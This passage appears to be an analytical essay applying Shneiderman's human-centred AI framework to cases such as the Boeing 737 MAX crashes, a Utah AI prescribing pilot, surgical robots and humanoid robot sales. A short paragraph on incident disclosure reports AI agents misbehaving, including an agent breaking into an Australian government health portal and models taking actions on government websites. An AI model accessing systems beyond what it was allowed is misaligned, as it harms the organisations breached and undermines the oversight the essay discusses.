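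*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the most practical proposal, which is to measure what supervisors do. It addresses the risk that a person may approve everything a program suggests without reading it, giving the program more autonomy than the rules specify. It proposes recording how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject suggestions. Assessors would also insert harmless but wrong suggestions to see whether reviewers catch them. This comes closer to the objective measure Shneiderman asked for, because it tests whether a person's involvement changes the outcome. It would not work for the pain pump, since only the patient can say whether a squeeze was a mistake.

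### When a design has earned less supervision

Shneiderman accepts that human control can reasonably shrink over time, writing that "effective and proven designs" can have more automation and less human supervision. Some products may therefore stay in the upper right corner only temporarily, moving down towards the airbag and the pacemaker as evidence builds up.

A pilot in Utah follows this path explicitly. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that an AI system from Nolla Health may now prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list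 of topical treatments, which works as an interlock much as the dose limit does on the pain pump.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system starts at level 5, where the computer acts if a person approves, and moves to about level 7, where it acts and reports afterwards. The physician's control falls as automation increases, the trade-off that Shneiderman meant his chart to avoid. The trade-off seems reasonable here because the drugs are mild and each step follows a period of checking.

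If a physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, the upper limit is about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for an acne cream but would not be for morphine. These figures assume that the physician reads each prescription carefully. Recording how often they change or reject one would help to show whether they do. Once a weekly sample replaces the review of every prescription, a fault that affects many patients should still be found fairly soon, but one that affects only a few, such as people with a rare allergy, could go unnoticed for months.

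## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation hidden from its pilots

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes less than five months apart, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told the pilots of the first aircraft that the software existed.

### What MCAS did

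The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Tilting it raises or lowers the nose. Pilots adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, so they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests showed that they made the nose tend to rise at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the first crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, Boeing added MCAS to meet a certification rule that the controls must not become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need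 no simulator training.

The original version followed a short set of rules:

1. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are the wing surfaces that pilots extend for take-off and landing.)
2. If the angle of attack passed a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, by up to 2.5° at a time.
3. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
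4. If a pilot pressed the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot let go, it started again if the angle still appeared too high.

The stabiliser moved at about 0.27° per second, so a full movement took roughly 9 seconds. It could travel only 4.2° nose-down, and two uncorrected movements were enough to reach that limit.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and did not compare it with the other. If that sensor stuck at a high value, it would satisfy the second rule even in level flight, and the fourth rule would make MCAS act repeatedly on the same false reading.

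Pulling back on the column, the most natural response for pilots, did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, this cuts off any nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was active because MCAS had to be able to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling up. The trim switches stopped MCAS for five seconds. Pilots could disconnect the trim motor altogether only with a pair of cutout switches beside the thrust levers, and they then had to adjust the trim by turning a wheel by hand.

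### Three flights

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it a year earlier.

On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and continued throughout the flight. Alerts indicated that the left and right instruments were showing different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain handed control to the first officer, then compared the instruments and worked out that his own were wrong. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold back, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. After 12 MCAS activations over 3 minutes 40 seconds, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor.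 He turned it back on, saw the nose drop again, and switched it off for the rest of the flight. In the aircraft's log he reported the mismatched instruments but left out the stick shaker, the stabiliser problem and his use of the switches.

The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft, as flight 610, and got the same alerts. About a minute after lift-off the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took another 3 minutes 40 seconds to find the checklist. In the last six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and held the aircraft at about 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer to take over, without explaining how much he had been trimming.

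The first officer pressed the trim switches too briefly. The captain had generally kept the stabiliser above 5 on the scale below, where 0 is fully nose-down.

| Local time | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Stabiliser setting reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
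| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

He was also pulling on the column with a force that rose from 65 to 93 pounds (29 to 42 kg) and later passed 100 pounds. The certification limit is 75 pounds. The recording stopped at 06:31:54, and all 189 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the second crash, on 10 March 2019, in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the reading from the right one. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for 9 seconds, and the captain only partly corrected it. He fully countered a second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew used the cutout switches.

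The pilots now had to keep pulling back to stay level. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months according to Flightradar24.

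### Excessive automation or bad engineering?

Shneiderman classes MCAS as excessive automation because it depended on one sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in switching to manual override. He says its designers believed it could not fail, and compares their attitude to the "algorithmic hubris" that critics saw in Google Flu Trends.

The investigations support him on the sensor and the manual. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the manual, arguing that it worked in the background and required no new procedure, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. The claim about training is partly right. Pilots of earlier 737s had learned a runaway stabiliser procedure that included the cutout switches, but the course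 for moving to the MAX did not repeat it.

Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS activated without cause, contrary to his claim that the designers thought it could not fail. It rated that hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to notice and correct the problem. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that they would respond within three seconds. On flight 610 the captain pulled back on the column in under two seconds, but he took about 10 seconds to use the trim switches the first time and about 8 seconds the second. Boeing's mistake was to expect too much of the pilots.

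The tests behind the rating were also too easy. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator to see how pilots reacted, but left out the stick shaker and the alerts that a bad sensor would also set off. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one. The first design could move the stabiliser only 0.6°, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests at low speed. The NTSB records that Boeing then had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in the simulator and kept the same rating, but KNKT found that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5° movement.

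The rating set the standard that the design had to meet. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million, which generally means using two sensors. KNKT estimated about one sensor failure per million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. That estimate is very rough because it assumes a single failure in a young fleet. Boeing's longer record shows 25 stick-shaker activations in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s, or about one per 10 million hours. On the numbers alone, Boeing might not have had to use a second sensor, but a hazardous rating would also have required a fuller analysis of how MCAS could fail.

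These findings support a rival interpretation, in which the crashes are weak evidence about autonomy and no evidence about AI. MCAS followed a fixed rule with a threshold. It did not learn, and Boeing did not design it to fly the aircraft. On this view, Boeing built a simple device badly and then hid it. The repair is consistent with this interpretation, because Boeing kept MCAS and changed its limits. The new version compares readings from the two sensors and does not activate if they differ by 5.5° or more. It activates only once per event, and Boeing states that pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

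The rival reading is right about the cause, and it also exposes a problem with Shneiderman's chart, which places the MAX at the high-automation edge. MCAS took over only a small part of the pilots' work, while an ordinary autopilot does far more of the flying and causes far less trouble. The pilots lacked control over MCAS because they could not foresee what it would do and did not know how to stop it. The redesign gave them more control without removing the automation, which supports Shneiderman's broader claim that designers can change one without reducing the other.

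Secrecy explains the first crash better than the second. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA told airlines to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The NTSB later pointed out that every MAX operator had received information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian investigators named MCAS and the false sensor reading as the only probable cause in their final report, quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The NTSB wanted the report to also include the crew's handling of the emergency. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later held senior safety posts at Delta and Airbus, said in AviationPros's *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators should have explored why the crew failed to take meaningful action.

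The crew's actions contributed to the crash, but this does little to excuse the design. The pilots found the right switches under heavy stress and still lost the aircraft because the stabiliser was already too far out of position. Instructions for stopping a machine are of limited use if people have only seconds to follow them.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general form of this problem in "Ironies of automation" (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

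People are bad at monitoring a display where little happens. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on one for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. If a computer makes decisions because it is quicker or better than a person, the person also cannot check each decision in time.

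Taking over is also hard because an operator who has to step in suddenly must first find out what the process has been doing for the last few minutes, which someone running it by hand would already know. By then something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal and has less time.

Meanwhile, operators' manual skills fade. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

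Only part of this applies to the MAX. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand, so lapses of vigilance were not the problem, though they were a greater concern in the 2016 Tesla crash. The difficulty of taking over suddenly is a closer match. The pilots had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while alerts pointed them towards the airspeed instruments, and the first officer of flight 610 then took the controls without knowing what the captain had been doing. The evidence for loss of skill is weak. KNKT found that the first officer had also struggled with checklists in training, so automation may not have caused his difficulty.

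Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is a better example of this. Ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The NTSB compares the crash to the MAX crashes because in each case a series of warnings did not lead the pilots to the right procedure.

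Bainbridge's point about designers best describes Boeing's decision. Boeing gave MCAS one sensor and relied on the pilots as the backup, which left the hardest part of the job to pilots who did not know they were responsible for it.

### When a machine should overrule the pilot

This does not mean that pilots should always have final control. Flight 610 had equipment that could warn of approaching ground but could not steer the aircraft away from it, and the warning sounded three seconds before the recording ended. The US Air Force, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed a system that can steer the aircraft away, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The Air Force began using it on F-16 fighters in 2014 and later on F-35s.

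The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It waits until that point to avoid interfering with deliberate low flying. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

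Auto GCAS mainly protects pilots who are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain, and in 2016 a student in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during one. His aircraft dived faster than sound while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and survived.

By the early 2020s the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This count comes from the organisations that use and sell the system, but individual cases are fairly easy to check, because flight data show how close the aircraft came to the ground and whether the pilot was responding. The Air Force attributes about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground, so the potential benefit is large.

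Auto GCAS and MCAS both follow fixed rules and take over the aircraft's pitch without a pilot's command. But pilots know about Auto GCAS and train with it. Its mistakes are also less dangerous, because a false alarm usually makes the aircraft climb, whereas a false reading made MCAS push an airliner towards the ground shortly after take-off.

This example fits Shneiderman's view, since he accepts airbags and other machines that must act faster than people can. It is harder to reconcile with any rule that a person must be able to stop a machine at the moment it acts, because an unconscious pilot cannot do so. The pilot exercises control earlier, by understanding the system and choosing to leave it on.

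### Fifteen recommendations

If bad engineering and weak oversight explain the MAX crashes, the most relevant part of Shneiderman's work is his advice on how to run projects and check them. *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (Shneiderman, 2020) makes 15 recommendations, which *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists on one page under three levels.

| Level | Aim | Recommendations |
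|---|---|---|
| Team | Reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
| Organisation | Safety culture | Leadership commitment to safety; hiring and training for safety; extensive reporting of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
| Industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurance against AI failures; pressure from civil society groups; work by professional bodies and research institutes |

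An audit trail is a record of what a system did, and Shneiderman wants every robot to keep one with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The MAX crashes show the value and limits of such records. Investigators could reconstruct flight 610 second by second, and Boeing sent pilots a bulletin eight days after the crash, but it had not changed MCAS when a second aircraft crashed four months later.

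The other team practices might have prevented the first crash. Realistic testing would have tested MCAS together with the alerts that a bad sensor triggers. A better workflow would have made Boeing update its stabiliser safety assessment when it raised MCAS's limit from 0.6° to 2.5°. An explainable interface would have shown pilots that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert, but a software error meant it worked only for the roughly 20% of airlines that bought an optional display. Bias testing, which looks for unfair treatment of groups such as women or ethnic minorities, has no counterpart in this case.

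At the level of the organisation, Shneiderman wants managers to learn from near misses. The flight of 28 October 2018 was a near miss, but Lion Air's safety office received a report outside working hours and did not process it until the next day, after the aircraft had taken off again. Boeing also had a warning when it discovered the fault in the sensor alert in 2017, but it decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020.

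Two of Shneiderman's recommendations at this level, internal review boards and industry standards, look weaker after the MAX. Boeing had a safety review board, which met after the Lion Air crash and confirmed that the missing alert was not a safety problem. Boeing's assumptions about pilots also matched industry standards, as KNKT notes, but the standards were wrong. Review boards and standards help only if someone is willing to question what the industry takes for granted.

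The FAA's oversight of Boeing was not independent enough. Since 2009 the FAA had let Boeing appoint people to carry out some certification work on the FAA's behalf. KNKT found that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the higher limit on MCAS, and that the FAA did not supervise the arrangement sufficiently. Accident investigators did better because they worked for separate bodies. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers check their assumptions about pilots against all the alerts that a failure could produce, on other airliners as well as the MAX.

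Shneiderman records objections at each level. Some developers consider the team practices a luxury when innovation is so fast. He replies that testing software properly before release will make it safer and more reliable. This is true, but he does not say who will pay for the testing. Sceptics also expect schedules, budgets and competition to weaken a company's commitment to safety. He proposes annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, though he admits that a serious commitment may take years to develop. Many industry leaders and policymakers fear that regulation will slow innovation, but he thinks rules on safety and fuel efficiency sped it up in cars.

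The objection about industry capture is the most damaging. Company experts often dominate the professional bodies that write standards, and may push for weak ones. Shneiderman suggests more diverse membership and open reporting, such as the public database of AI incidents associated with the Partnership on AI, a group that includes companies and non-profits. This would help outsiders notice problems but not give them the power to stop a product.

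The MAX strengthens the objection because Shneiderman takes much of his advice from civil aviation, which already had recorders, incident reporting, review boards and a regulator. These safeguards did not prevent the first crash or the second, four months later, though they allowed investigators to find the causes and regulators to ground the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. A young industry that copied aviation could expect to learn from its disasters, but to prevent the first one it would need more independent checks than Boeing faced.

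### What has become law

Some of the 15 recommendations are now legally binding on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (November 2026), describes three state laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), covers the Illinois audits.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirements |
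|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration open, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

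The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws would have covered MCAS, because it was not an AI model, and they leave out most smaller companies that build AI into products. The Illinois audits come closest to Shneiderman's proposal for external auditors. Their value will depend on how much access the auditors have and whether they are free to displease the companies they examine. The lack of that freedom was the weakness of the FAA's arrangement with Boeing.

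Developers have also begun to publish incidents themselves. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Such reporting resembles the openness Shneiderman asks for, but the companies choose what to include and when. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September.

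The new deadlines are much shorter than that, but they apply only to incidents that meet a legal definition. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A breach with minor effects could fall outside it, as could most near misses, which Shneiderman wants organisations to report routinely. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. By contrast, anyone can read KNKT's account of the Lion Air flight that landed safely the night before the crash.

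## Surgical robots and humanoid robots: tools or teammates

Shneiderman thinks bad designs often start from a bad metaphor. Designers who picture a machine as a colleague tend to give it a voice, a face and decisions of its own, whereas picturing it as a camera or a crane makes them think about its controls. He therefore asks designers to change their metaphors. He sets out four pairs, each with one metaphor from the emulation goal and one from the application goal, and proposes a compromise between the two.

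| Emulation metaphor | Application metaphor | Compromise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool | AI methods work inside the product, and the user steers with visible controls | A music recommender with sliders |
| Teammate | Tele-operated device, or "tele-bot" | The machine supplies sensors, precision and automatic low-level functions, and people make the critical decisions | NASA's Mars rovers |
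| Autonomous system | Control centre | The machine acts alone where speed requires it, and people watch, step in and review the records | A hospital's patient-monitoring room |
| Social robot | Active appliance | The product borrows from robotics research but takes whatever shape suits the task | A dishwasher |

The compromises favour the tool metaphor, which determines almost everything users see, while AI research supplies the hidden parts. A researcher who hoped to build a machine that converses and takes the initiative gains little from them. The pairs also overlap. In *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review of Shneiderman's book, Taylor (2022) classes tele-operated devices, appliances and control centres as supertools.

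*Why we need human-centered AI* (The Next Web, 2022) includes cash machines among its examples of appliances. They do the job well and look nothing like bank clerks. In a 2021 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman gives the example of an older person who needs help after dinner. Conventional AI, he writes, might lead to a home robot that clears the plates and takes them to the kitchen. He would rather build a small dishwasher into or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in. He thinks this supports the person's agency, while the robot erodes it. That seems right for someone who can still lift a plate, but someone who can't would get more independence from the robot.

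### The da Vinci system

Shneiderman's model for tele-operated devices is the da Vinci surgical system, labelled a "Tele-Bot" in the slides for a talk (Shneiderman, 2021). US regulators first cleared it for general keyhole surgery in 2000. Intuitive, the American company that makes it, tells patients that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the operation.

In ordinary keyhole surgery, the surgeon stands over the patient and works through small cuts with a camera and long, straight instruments. With the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres away, looks into a three-dimensional viewer and moves two hand controllers. Robotic arms hold the camera and the instruments, and an assistant at the operating table changes the instruments when necessary. The computer turns the surgeon's hand movements into instrument movements as follows:

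- It scales them down. At a 3:1 setting, moving a hand 3 cm moves the instrument tip 1 cm.
- It filters out tremor.
- It bends the instrument tips like a wrist, which straight instruments cannot do.
- It stops the arms from responding if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, which is an interlock.

Early versions of the da Vinci surgical robot gave the surgeon no sense of touch. The da Vinci 5, which US regulators cleared in 2024, can pass some of the force at the instrument tip to the surgeon's hands.

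The machine gives the surgeon a better view and carries out the movements, while the surgeon interprets the view and decides what to do, including where to cut. Taylor, a roboticist at Cornell Tech, therefore describes this kind of surgery as a case for high human control and low automation. That puts it in the upper left of Shneiderman's chart rather than the upper right, though counting the scaling and filtering as automation would move it to the right. Either way, it is an easy case for opponents of machine teammates, because the machine has no judgement for anyone to defer to.

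Taylor nevertheless uses the da Vinci against Shneiderman. She argues that supertools cannot simply replace robots, because robots can sometimes do physical things that people cannot, such as work through smaller cuts. The example doesn't help her much, since a surgeon controls the da Vinci throughout and Shneiderman already approves of it. Her better, broader proposal is that embodied machines that make decisions should have interfaces that let people understand those decisions.

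### Do patients do better?

Comparisons with open surgery overstate the robot's benefit because they also include the benefit of smaller cuts. John Yaxley and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 326 Australian men to robot-assisted or open prostate removal. Urinary and sexual function were similar in the two groups after 12 weeks. The men in the robot group lost about a third as much blood (444 ml against 1,338 ml) and went home after an average of 1.6 days instead of 3.3. One surgeon did all the robotic operations and another did all the open ones, so the trial compared the surgeons as well as the methods. In a British trial of bladder removal, James Catto and colleagues (2022) found that patients spent a median of 82 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital after robotic surgery, compared with 80 after open surgery.

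Comparing robotic surgery with keyhole surgery by hand comes closer to isolating what the robot adds. David Jayne and colleagues (2017) did this in the ROLARR trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Qingyang Feng and colleagues (2025) reported a larger Chinese trial, REAL, which randomised 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum. Within three years, the cancer had come back in or near the same place in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the other group. The robot probably helps in a deep, narrow space such as the pelvis, at least with practised surgeons.

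Precise tools and full human control are not always enough for a good outcome, as a trial of cervical cancer surgery showed. Pedro Ramirez and colleagues (2018) assigned 631 women with early cervical cancer to keyhole or open surgery, and about one in six of the keyhole operations used a robot. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the keyhole group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open group. The surgeons had chosen every movement, but controlling an operation does not ensure that it is the right one to perform.

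These trials support the da Vinci as a product in some operations, but they do not test Shneiderman's metaphor because no group had a surgical "teammate".

### Surgical robots that do the cutting

A few surgical robots carry out whole steps themselves. Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 surgical robots that US regulators cleared between 2015 and 2023 and classified 86% at the lowest level of autonomy, where the surgeon keeps continuous control. Only 6% were at a level where the machine can plan or perform a task subject to the surgeon's approval.

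The AquaBeam system, which treats enlarged prostates with a jet of water, shows how such a step can work. The surgeon marks the tissue to remove on an ultrasound image, checks the plan and presses a foot pedal. The machine then moves the jet by itself, and the surgeon can stop it by lifting their foot. In a study of 181 men, Peter Gilling and colleagues (2018) compared it with the standard operation, in which the surgeon cuts the tissue away with an electric loop. Cutting took 4 minutes with the jet and 27 by hand. Six months later, symptoms had improved by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale in the water-jet group and by 15.1 in the other. Among sexually active men, 10% of the water-jet group could no longer ejaculate, compared with 36% of the other group.

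This is a better example of high control combined with high automation than the da Vinci. The surgeon decides which tissue to remove and can stop the machine at any moment, while the machine does all the cutting. The combination works because the surgeon can mark the goal on an image before the cutting starts, much as a person with diabetes can set a glucose target.

Most soft-tissue surgery is harder to specify in advance, because the tissue moves and changes shape. In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues trained a robot to do part of a gallbladder removal by imitating recordings of people doing it. One neural network uses the camera images to produce the next instruction in words, such as placing a clip on a duct. Another turns the instruction and the images into movements. In tests on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, the robot completed all 17 steps every time without help, though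 more slowly than an expert surgeon. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31%, and the tests did not include bleeding or the movement caused by breathing.

Kim and colleagues used the arms of a da Vinci research system, so the same hardware can be a tele-operated device or an autonomous surgeon. The metaphor therefore describes an arrangement between people and a machine, not the machine itself. A person can also correct this robot in ordinary language, for example by telling it to move an arm to the left. Speech is one of the controls here, whereas Shneiderman associates talking machines with machines that pretend to be people.

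### Humanoids in late 2026

Shneiderman expected humanlike robots to keep failing as products. His examples include Postal Buddy, a self-service kiosk with a friendly persona that the US Postal Service tried and dropped in the early 1990s, and Asimo, the walking robot that Honda introduced in 2000 and retired in 2022. Taylor agrees with him about Asimo, which was popular at trade shows but struggled with basic practical tasks. Postal Buddy had no humanlike body, so its failure is evidence about machines with personalities more than about humanoid robots. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Shneiderman wrote that humanlike social robots "remain novelties, mostly confined to entertainment".

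Sales have since grown sharply, but the counts differ. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the lowest count, from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body whose figure excludes consumer and military robots. IDC (2026), a market research company, counts shipments of every kind, while *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) gives production figures from the research company Interact Analysis. For the first half of 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) uses figures from the analysts Counterpoint Research, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* uses those of a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global. The highest count comes from the head of a Chinese industry body, quoted in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖,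 2026).

| Source of the count | Period | Humanoids | What buyers used them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | About 7,000 sold | Industrial and professional use only, with many going to research or data collection |
| IDC | 2025 | Over 18,000 shipped | Over 85% for performances, education, data collection and guided tours |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | Over 20,000 produced | About 10% for real-world applications |
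| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 shipped | Over 60% for entertainment, research and data, 19% for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13% for manufacturing, 5% for warehouses |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,000 shipped | Over 70% for industrial and commercial uses |
| Chinese industry body | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 shipped from China | No breakdown |

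The two breakdowns for 2026 look contradictory, perhaps partly because "commercial" could include robots rented out to dance at shop openings. Counterpoint's categories are more informative. By its figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, or about 300,000 every six months.

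Humanoid robots already work in factories, but on a small scale. According to 杨, robots from the Chinese company AgiBot work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and a two-armed robot from Galbot, also Chinese, passed its acceptance test at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. The Galbot robot runs on wheels. The International Federation of Robotics does not require a humanoid to have legs, so some of the robots it counts as humanoids are already closer to appliances than to imitation people. The federation's secretary general told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants.

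In the United States, the gap between investment and use is wide. Agility Robotics listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an article on an investment site, reports that Agility's revenue for the first half of that year was $174,362, none of it from robot sales, and that its flagship customer had three of its robots. Chinese makers are doing far better. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that Unitree, AgiBot's main rival, made a nine-month profit of 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan. Some of that came from Unitree's four-legged robots.

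People still steer many of these machines from a distance. The best-known home humanoid is NEO, which the Norwegian-American company 1X offers for $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that deliveries to American homes were due in late 2026 and that human operators would control the robot at first. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it in October as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Wang expects most deployments to remain partly autonomous in the near term and thinks humanoids' first truly commercial jobs will be remotely operated, in dangerous places and where labour costs differ greatly between regions.

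In Shneiderman's terms, NEO under remote control is a tele-operated device with the body of a social robot. A person is in control, as he wants, but not the right person. A surgeon at a da Vinci console is responsible for the patient, whereas NEO's operator is a stranger looking through a camera into the owner's home. The owner can refuse to let the operator in, but then goes without the operator's help.

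The forecast was wrong about sales, since makers now sell tens of thousands of humanoids a year and at least one maker is profitable. It was much more accurate about useful work, because most of the machines still went to entertainment, research and data collection in the first half of 2026. Some people who build robots are no more optimistic than he was. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in October that of about 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025, only a few thousand were actually working, as Nexithon Technologies reports. Wang puts the commercial turning point after 2032.

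Recent growth in humanoid robot shipments fits Shneiderman's view less well. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter alone, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), and most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. This is social robotics, the use he doubted most. Shipments don't measure whether visitors still want to talk to the robot after a year, since Postal Buddy also got as far as installation. Repeat orders and hours of paid work would be a better test.

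His argument also omits the best reason for giving a factory robot a human shape, which is practical rather than social. Stairs, door handles and hand tools suit human bodies, and a robot with arms and hands can learn from recordings of people. The Next Web praised Boston Dynamics for selling Stretch, a box-moving robot that looks nothing like a person, but in January 2026 the company also announced a commercial version of its humanoid Atlas.

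### Three arguments against machine teammates

Shneiderman makes three arguments against the teammate metaphor that do not depend on robot sales. The first extends his point about responsibility. Human teammates can share blame, but nobody can sue a robot or strike it off a professional register, and he worries that calling it a partner obscures this. Second, he argues that computers can have distinctive capabilities, such as enormous databases, superhuman sensors and powerful mechanical arms. A designer who models a machine on a human colleague may fail to use them. Third, he holds that creativity belongs to people, who use computers as instruments for it.

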